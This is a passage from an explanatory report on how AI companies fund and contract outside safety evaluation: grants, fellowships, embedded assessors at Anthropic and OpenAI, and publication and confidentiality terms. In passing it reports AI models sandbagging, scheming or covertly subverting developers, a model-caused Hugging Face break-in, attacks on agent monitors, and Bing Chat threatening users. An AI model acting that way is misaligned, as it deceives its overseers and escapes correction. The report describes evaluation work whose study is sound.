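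The later round was competitive. In late 2024 the fund called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. It received over 100 proposals and chose 11. These shared more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects ranging from tools for detecting dangerous proteins to a University of Toronto study of how AI agents punish one another for breaking rules. Some of the money went to benchmarks and trials. None of the 11 titles mentions synthetic content. The announcement came in December 2025, about a year after the calls, which is long enough for AI companies to release several models.

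The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund. The fund is meant partly to pay for independent evaluation of the companies' models, but it no longer has an independent administrator between the companies and the researchers.

That doesn't show that the Forum favoured convenient projects. The calls predated the change, and one award went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, whose findings could well embarrass a developer. But the announcement describes the selection only as "a rigorous review process" and names no reviewers, so a rejected applicant cannot tell whether member companies' employees had a vote. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", which gives whoever defines a bottleneck a lot of influence. It could restore some of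 the lost independence by naming an outside panel and publishing its rules on conflicts of interest. The multi-agent fund is more independent because a charity runs it.

### Fellowships

A fellowship supports a person, often early in their career, whereas a grant supports a project. Anthropic's Fellows Program, announced in December 2024, offered $2,100 a week for six months, about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs, and mentors from the company's staff. For its 2026 cohorts, it advertised four-month terms with $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. At those rates, a fellow costs roughly $125,000 per term, not counting the mentors' time.

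Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to fellows, who choose among them and shape them with a mentor. Fellows aim to produce a public paper, and Anthropic reported that more than 80% of its first cohort did. OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026, with a first cohort running from September to the following February. OpenAI provides a stipend, computing support and mentoring, and expects fellows to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. It sets the priority areas and gives fellows credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems.

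Fellowships are a good way to train people for a field that has too few of them, but they are poorly suited to checking a company's claims. A fellow who finds that a mentor's safety technique doesn't work has to contradict someone who may later recommend them for a job. A second mentor from outside the company would help. It is also worth checking whether fellows have ever published a test of the company's own safety claims. If they haven't, the mentors' interests are probably limiting what the fellows study.

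### Contracted tests, methodology reviews and expert probing

When the research question is about an unreleased model, the company has to let outsiders see it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways to do this.

In a contracted test, an outside team applies its own methods to the model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders test it for abilities such as working alone on long tasks, deceiving its overseers, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. The testers received early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Those working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without its safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's abilities. Several teams could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate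 underperformance. OpenAI offers every tester money, credits or both, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

Contracted tests often start too late. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research had more to compare when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, for deception, scheming and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* reports comparisons with pre-release checkpoints and earlier models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company long before customers get it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo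 has an interest in this argument because it sells this kind of work, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

In a methodology review, outsiders check how a company ran and interpreted its own tests, without repeating them. This makes sense when repeating the tests would be too expensive. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain them to reach its "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders had the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers, who recommended changes.

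A company may give reviewers access to internal documents and staff. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees. Reviewers can also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

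The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of confirmation from assessments that apply independent methods. The distinction matters when a company has overlooked something. If Anthropic had never tested for a certain kind of sabotage, for example, a reviewer might notice the gap but would have no results to examine. A company that suspects it has gaps like this in its testing should commission new tests.

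In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks on a model and score how much it helped. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they had devised, using versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that it had trained to answer any request. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Experts can judge whether advice would work in a real laboratory, which a multiple-choice test cannot show. They are less reliable at judging how novices would do. For instance, an expert may correct a mistake in the model's instructions without noticing, when the same mistake would make a beginner fail. If a company needs to know how novices would perform, it needs a trial with novices.

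### Anthropic's agreements with METR and SecureBio

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with lasting access to a company's internal models, records and staff. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic committed to admitting them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders would therefore see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

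Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits. METR has a broad task covering the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, and it reports to the public. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

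SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a much smaller role. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic has three tiers of access:

- At the lowest, where SecureBio is, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish.
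- At the middle tier they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
- At the highest, where METR is alone, they add employee-like access.

Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

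METR's work at Anthropic has shown what outside researchers miss without internal access. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration was much clearer in unreleased models than in public ones. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the trend, so readers lack some of the evidence they need to judge how long it will last.

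### OpenAI's agreements with four teams

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November and also cited its obligations under the White House accord. It named METR and Apollo Research, along with Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works).

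| Team | Task | Scale | Access | Audience and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Publication under OpenAI's protocol for assessors |
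| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, safety documents | Public report on released models; full version to a board committee |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

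Apollo Research has four claims to check: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that subversion has not happened in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

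METR sets its own priorities within the run it is studying. This builds on an exercise reported in October. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its contract bars it from publishing results about models used only inside the company, so a finding that such a model deceives its testers would reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

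Goodfire works more like a contractor. Its findings go first to the people building the models, who can use them immediately. That may do more for safety than a public report, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent judgement of OpenAI. The blogger thezvi makes the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

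### Is this employee-level access?

Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI, but they do not have it, as Transluce says in its own announcement. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports two limits identified by Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale: no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and only two teams seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

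Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the teams investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI concedes part of the point in a footnote to its own announcement, where it says that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. None of the four teams is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

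A narrow task does have the advantage that a small team can finish it. Apollo's six people might settle four claims in four months, whereas METR's six at Anthropic could spend all their time reading. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, makes this argument in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Similarly, in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

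A company's first embedded team would probably do better with a few specific claims to check and the freedom to follow evidence beyond them. The scope is too narrow if the company keeps refusing the team's requests for records. A team that has the records but leaves most of them unread needs more people.

### Who picks the researchers

In nearly every form of commission, the company chooses who does the work. Its staff or invited experts score grant applications and admit fellows, and it decides which organisations may test a model. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since these people will see secrets that would be very valuable to competitors. But a company could use the same power to turn away its most persistent critics, and outsiders would struggle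 to prove it.

Anthropic has published four conditions for evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Independence includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Anthropic compares its system to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. However, Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. A company could follow the banking model more closely by publishing its criteria and letting an outside body choose from the organisations that meet them.

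### The small supply of evaluators

Such a body would have few candidates to choose from. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model, the company named the US and UK government institutes and, as examples of private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Two of those three are among its four embedded teams. METR grew out of the group at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 in 2023. Apollo, SecureBio and Faculty, now evaluators for OpenAI or Anthropic, were among the 11 grantees in the AI Safety Fund's later round.

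One drawback of relying on the same few organisations is that they have limited time. METR's list of updates shows eight tests or reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and systems between March and early November 2026, before its latest assignment at OpenAI.

They also end up close to the work they review. SecureBio helped build several of the tests in Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an online digest of that assessment. If the August risk report relies on the same tests, SecureBio is partly reviewing its own work. Few organisations know the subject well enough to replace it, but Anthropic could ask a second reviewer to examine those tests.

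An error by one evaluator can affect several companies. ITPro has identified Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-5, as the source of misconfigurations that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also a good target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and later tried to reach its internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

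The scarcity of evaluators gives established ones some bargaining power. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can refuse assignments whose terms it dislikes. A new organisation that needs the contract, and the access to build a reputation, is more likely to accept such terms. Companies that want more evaluators will therefore have to give newcomers real access as well as money, perhaps by pairing them with an experienced team on a contracted test before embedding them.

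## Agreeing access, confidentiality and the right to publish

An outside team signs an agreement with the company before it sees an unreleased model, and the terms largely determine whether the public learns what the team finds. Few outsiders read these agreements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

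METR's early work shows how weak an assessor's position can be. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. It therefore asked people not to say it had audited either model.

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the outside teams that test its models before release. Anyone negotiating a similar contract can compare OpenAI's public description of its terms with the wording those teams sign.

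### Access and security

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement cover four areas: access rights, security, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection for evaluators. It also warns that nobody can easily predict every kind of access an evaluator will need. An agreement should therefore include a way for the evaluator to request more access and a deadline for the company's answer.

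The details of access can determine what a team finds. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that the longest period of continuous access for outside testers of its o3 model was more than two weeks. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still capped the number. Caps matter most for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a team that can run only 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI also offered, where technically feasible, not to keep records of the testers' prompts and the model's answers. Testers who want to reuse their questions should ask for this, because a developer that keeps the questions could train later models on them.

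Companies have good reason to demand security in return. They can give evaluators company laptops, log what they do and limit each person to the files they need. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. For example, if all the notes are on a company laptop, the evaluators lose their evidence when the company ends the contract.

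A company can instead require the evaluator to protect the notes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

### What OpenAI's contracts cover

The clause on publication deals with "work product", meaning whatever the assessor creates or discovers. Assessors either keep the right to use this work for research, publication and teaching, or receive that right back from OpenAI as a licence. A licence back implies that under some contracts OpenAI owns the work. In both cases the assessor must meet three conditions:

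- the use is not commercial;
- it discloses no confidential information, unless OpenAI has given written permission in advance;
- OpenAI has reviewed and approved the publication in writing.

The ban on commercial use could hurt firms that test models for a living. A firm that builds a new hacking test while working for OpenAI might be unable to sell it to Google. Before the work starts, such a firm should list the tests it already owns and negotiate the right to reuse any new ones.

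OpenAI defines confidential information broadly, to include anything the assessor learns about the company's business and technology, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor may therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much the company paid or that it could block the report. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the assessor can show it already had, or that it received legitimately from someone else.

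An unreleased model's outputs are confidential, and so is anything the assessor creates or discovers by using it. This depends on whether the model is public when the assessor proposes to publish, not when it was tested, so a launch can make confidential findings publishable. But OpenAI counts every version and snapshot separately, and it may never release an early checkpoint or a version trained to answer any request. Results from those versions would then stay confidential even after the finished model goes on sale, although they often reveal the most about dangerous abilities.

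Another excerpt ends confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information to an assessor, except for trade secrets, which assessors must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. An assessor who learned of a fault in December 2025 would have to wait until December 2027 to disclose it, when customers may have moved on to a different model.

The excerpt with the time limit also lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without approval. The clause on publication has no such exception. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and took them from more than one agreement, which probably explains the difference. Assessors who have read only the blog post can't assume they have the more generous terms.

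The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's reply and list no acceptable reasons for refusing. In the accompanying post, OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract gives it broader power. Assessors may also disclose information when a law or court order requires it, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts allows them to warn a regulator on their own initiative.

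### Released and unreleased models, step by step

Suppose a team tests an early checkpoint of a model in March, and OpenAI releases the finished model in June. Under OpenAI's terms, the team would work out what it can publish as follows:

1. Record which version of the model produced each result.
2. On the planned publication date, check whether that exact version is available to the public.
3. If it is, and the team ran the test independently on the public product, publish without asking. OpenAI confirmed this right to the Future of Life Institute. If the team did the work under a contract with the stricter publication clause, it still needs written approval.
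4. If that version is not public, ask OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI alone decides.
5. If OpenAI refuses, repeat the test on the released model and publish the new results. Otherwise, wait two years if the contract has that limit and the information is not a trade secret.

OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include about the team's work, although it shows assessors any summary it plans to publish. Another developer in the same survey said it had promised to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions, but it declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise.

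Repeating the test works well for a fault that ordinary users could encounter, such as bad medical advice. It is less useful for an ability that the safeguards now hide, or for deception that testers could detect only by reading the model's raw chain of thought. If OpenAI never releases the model, testers cannot repeat the test.

### How other agreements compare

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and said in a note on independence that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post because it had received sensitive information. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would look for confidential material and would not cover conclusions about risk. METR reported that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR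 warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The communications team's involvement is also hard to explain if the review was only for confidential material, since lawyers and engineers are better placed to find it.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's explanation, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR wanted to use. The private reports at least ensured that each company received the full findings, regardless of what the public saw.

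Grants usually involve fewer secrets, but their terms vary just as much. Researchers funded by OpenAI to study teenagers must send the company a final report and, in the first quarter of 2027, an update with early findings where appropriate. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not make it a condition of funding. The company could therefore learn of a problem months before parents do, and parents might never hear of it if the researchers choose not to publish. A separate grant agreement may add conditions. Applicants should check it for an approval clause before they accept, because the call leaves open whether OpenAI can veto publication.

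Anthropic promises more in its programme on wellbeing. Grantees will work "fully independently" and publish their tests as open-source projects. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, reports that Anthropic will neither veto nor embargo findings, and that grantees must disclose the funding in everything they produce. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither a veto nor an embargo. In its guidance for applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks them to release enough code and data for others to reproduce the results, but the guidance doesn't cover control over publication. The promise not to veto or embargo findings therefore rests on Vota's report, and a grantee should have it written into the grant agreement.

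The research network on AI and children that OpenAI supports has a broader promise of independence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports the company's account of the charter it signed in November 2026, under which research teams keep control of their conclusions and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. A duty to publish inconclusive results is valuable because a funder could otherwise leave disappointing studies unpublished without using a veto. OpenAI's announcement did not name the teams or give a timetable, so it is too early to know how well the promise works.

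The table compares these terms with those of the embedded assessments.

| Arrangement | What becomes public | Who can block or cut it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests before release | Whatever OpenAI approves; excerpts or summaries in system cards | OpenAI |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | A post by METR | OpenAI, where the post relied on non-public information |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | One public report; each company also gets a private one | Each company, for its own non-public evidence |
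| OpenAI's grants on teenagers | Publication optional; report to OpenAI compulsory | Depends on the grant agreement |
| Anthropic's grants on wellbeing | Open-source tests | Nobody, according to Vota |
| OpenAI's support for the children's network | All findings, according to OpenAI | Research teams control their conclusions |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's reports | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but has no veto |
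| Apollo inside OpenAI | Two reports | OpenAI can remove secrets but not unfavourable findings |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A report on released models | The contract bars results on models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI has agreed to very different terms for different kinds of work. It can evidently accept assessors who publish unfavourable findings, so a new assessor who is offered the stricter clause can cite that precedent.

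### Payment and disclosure

OpenAI keeps payment independent of the results. A contract should do this and also protect payment if the company refuses to let the assessor publish. Otherwise, a small organisation that needs the money might soften its report to get it approved.

METR's *Featured Research* explains that the group takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Donations fund METR, and it promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It still depends on the companies, because a company can withdraw the access METR needs for its next study. Readers should therefore know about free access as well as payments.

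OpenAI asks applicants for its grants for research on teenagers to declare industry funding and other conflicts of interest, but the call does not require them to disclose these to readers. Anthropic's reported rule for its wellbeing grants is better in this respect, because a parent or doctor who finds the study will see who paid for it.

### Should the company approve the report?

Companies give three main reasons, all reasonable, for reviewing a report before it is published: security, trade secrets and accuracy. A report might explain how to get around a model's safeguards, or reveal a training method that cost millions to develop. It might also contain mistakes, such as blaming the model for an error that the company's engineers would immediately trace to a faulty connection. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

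The objection to letting a company approve a report is that the company could suppress it. Even without refusing approval, a company could take two months to reply, and the findings may then appear after customers have adopted the model. An assessor who wants another contract might also leave out a damaging passage before the company sees the draft.

OpenAI can point to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that it reviewed and allowed them to publish. Apollo's report on o1 covered tests for scheming, a subject unlikely to bring OpenAI good publicity. But the public sees only the reports that OpenAI approved. OpenAI could answer the objection to its reviews much better by publishing how many reports assessors submitted, how long each review took, and how many reports it refused or made cuts to.

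### Narrower clauses

A company can protect itself against all three dangers without a general right of approval. For security, it can list in advance the details it may remove, such as instructions for making a weapon or working attack code. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises a similar proposal from its Canadian counterpart, under which evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and techniques that got around safeguards. If testers found that a model helped with a difficult step in growing a pathogen, the company could remove the step, and readers would still learn that the model had helped and how often.

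Trade secrets, such as model architecture and training methods, can have their own list. The report should mark each cut, and the assessor should be free to say whether it was justified, as METR is at Anthropic. Readers still lose some evidence, as they did when Anthropic cut parts of METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research. But those readers knew that something was missing and could trust the conclusion less. Under a general approval clause, Anthropic could have blocked the whole report, and readers might never have known that it existed.

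A company needs only a right to comment to help keep the report accurate. It might get three weeks to point out mistakes, after which the assessor decides what to change and the company can publish a reply. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would all benefit from stronger rights for assessors, so the proposal needs careful examination. But financial auditors and journalists also check facts with their subjects without letting them approve the result.

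Publication terms are harder to agree for unreleased models, because the conclusion itself may be secret. If an assessor reports publicly that an unannounced model can break into banks, competitors learn how far the company has got, even if the technical details are removed. Delaying publication might help. The assessor could send the full report to the company's board immediately and publish the conclusion when the company releases the model or after a fixed period, such as six months, whichever comes first. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, a board committee already receives the full version, but the agreement sets no date after which Transluce can publish findings about a model that OpenAI never releases.

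OpenAI would give up little by accepting these limits. METR says OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol post was already confined to confidentiality and intellectual property. If OpenAI wrote that understanding into its contracts, it would lose only a power it did not use in that case, and METR would no longer need to warn readers about it.

### Common standards

Evaluators are trying to agree on common terms so that each one doesn't have to negotiate alone. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch in San Diego of a network of independent evaluation organisations. The network planned to use the event to release AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for third-party evaluation. A company that promises to follow AEF-1 should attach it to the contract and list every departure from it, because a single exception on publication could matter more than all the conditions the company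 accepted.

Brundage and colleagues have a different reason for proposing standard terms of engagement. They want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and make people wait before moving between a company and an organisation that audits it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes rotating evaluators so that they do not become too close to a company after repeated assignments. Rotation would be difficult at present because there are so few qualified evaluators.

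Regulators may eventually set some of these terms. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice. Rules on independence that included a right to publish would help new organisations most, because they have the least power to negotiate that right themselves.

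### Clauses to ask for

- **More access on request, with a deadline for the answer.** Without this, a team that discovers halfway through that it needs another set of records may run out of time.
- **The right to keep notes and reuse tests.** Otherwise the company can end the contract and keep the evidence, or stop the assessor from running the same test on a competitor's model.
- **A narrow definition of confidential information.** If it includes the assessor's own findings and the terms of the contract, the assessor may be unable to tell readers who paid or who approved the report.
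- **Redaction only in listed categories, with every cut marked.** A general right of approval lets the company remove a conclusion because it is embarrassing.
- **A fixed period for comments, after which the assessor may publish.** Without a deadline, the company can delay a report until nobody needs it.
- **A date for publishing conclusions about unreleased models and versions.** Without one, a company can keep a dangerous finding secret indefinitely by never releasing the version that produced it.
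- **Permission to warn the board and regulators.** Without it, an assessor who finds an urgent danger may have to choose between silence and breaking the contract.
- **Payment for completed work, whether or not the company likes it or allows publication.** If the fee depends on approval, the assessor has a reason to write a report that the company will approve.
- **Disclosure of money, credits and free access in every publication.** Readers who don't know about the support can't take it into account.
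- **A duty to publish negative and inconclusive results.** If publication is optional, the studies that appear may give a more favourable picture than the full set.

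## Whether company money changes the findings

Even when a contract gives researchers the right to publish, they might have reached different findings with another funder. A company can influence what the public learns without falsifying anything, by affecting which questions researchers ask, who gets the data, which results appear, how reports describe them, and whose careers depend on the next grant.

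### Influence without fraud

Coca-Cola funds research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but people who hear mainly about exercise may think less about sugar. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this industrial distraction. They argue that technology companies have done the same by supporting research on how users behave but little on how products work. An AI company could do this unintentionally, for example by funding studies of why some people become attached to chatbots but no studies of which design features encourage attachment.

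Control over data can have a similar effect. Meta agreed to give four research teams data about teenage users, but barred them from requesting the content those teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams could not have found this with the data Meta offered.

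A company can also publish selectively. Meta's researchers have reported that Facebook helps people cope with grief and encourages them to vote. They have also described a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Meta paper about a measure that failed. Without reports of failures, readers can't tell whether the success was typical or lucky. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly criticize Microsoft for never publishing a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

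The standard of proof affects how researchers describe a result. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were really no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In a study of Facebook's benefits for wellbeing, Meta used a threshold of 0.1. In a 2020 experiment with outside academics, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% when people stopped using the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. The team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and reported no significant effect. Such corrections are good practice, because a study with many outcomes will produce some significant results by chance. But a company that applies a stricter standard to harms than to benefits will tend to find more benefits.

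Money also affects which researchers prosper. Drug companies once funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of these scientists became prominent. The companies could get the results they wanted by choosing whom to fund, without any scientist having to change a result.

Outside researchers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, three former members of OpenAI's safety staff alleged that the company had fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, feared that OpenAI would also end its relationship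 with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR and in November named it as one of its embedded assessors. Whichever side is right about the firings, employees who followed the dispute may hesitate to answer an assessor's questions.

### What drug trials show

The best measurements come from medicine, where most published trials declare who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

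The table gives the main results. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
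| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found a drug effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies did. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment, and did no worse on the other standard checks for bias. Someone who checks only that a study followed proper procedure could therefore miss its sponsor's influence. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists where the reviewers thought this influence might enter, including the framing of the question, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

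The comparison doesn't prove that money caused the difference. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works, in which case an honest study would often favour the sponsor. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive", but the review rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

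*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a later study of 409 industry-sponsored trials, found a similar pattern. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders.

These findings are a warning for AI companies, but they don't show how large the bias in AI risk research might be. Most of that research is about harm, and the review's evidence on harms came from only four papers. The interval is so wide that sponsored studies might have been much more favourable on harms, or less favourable. Medicine also has registries where researchers record trials before they begin, so outsiders can look for trials whose results were never published. But a funder of AI research can abandon a project without leaving any public record.

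### What studies of technology research show

Studies of technology research mostly count researchers' ties to companies and don't compare the results of funded and independent work.

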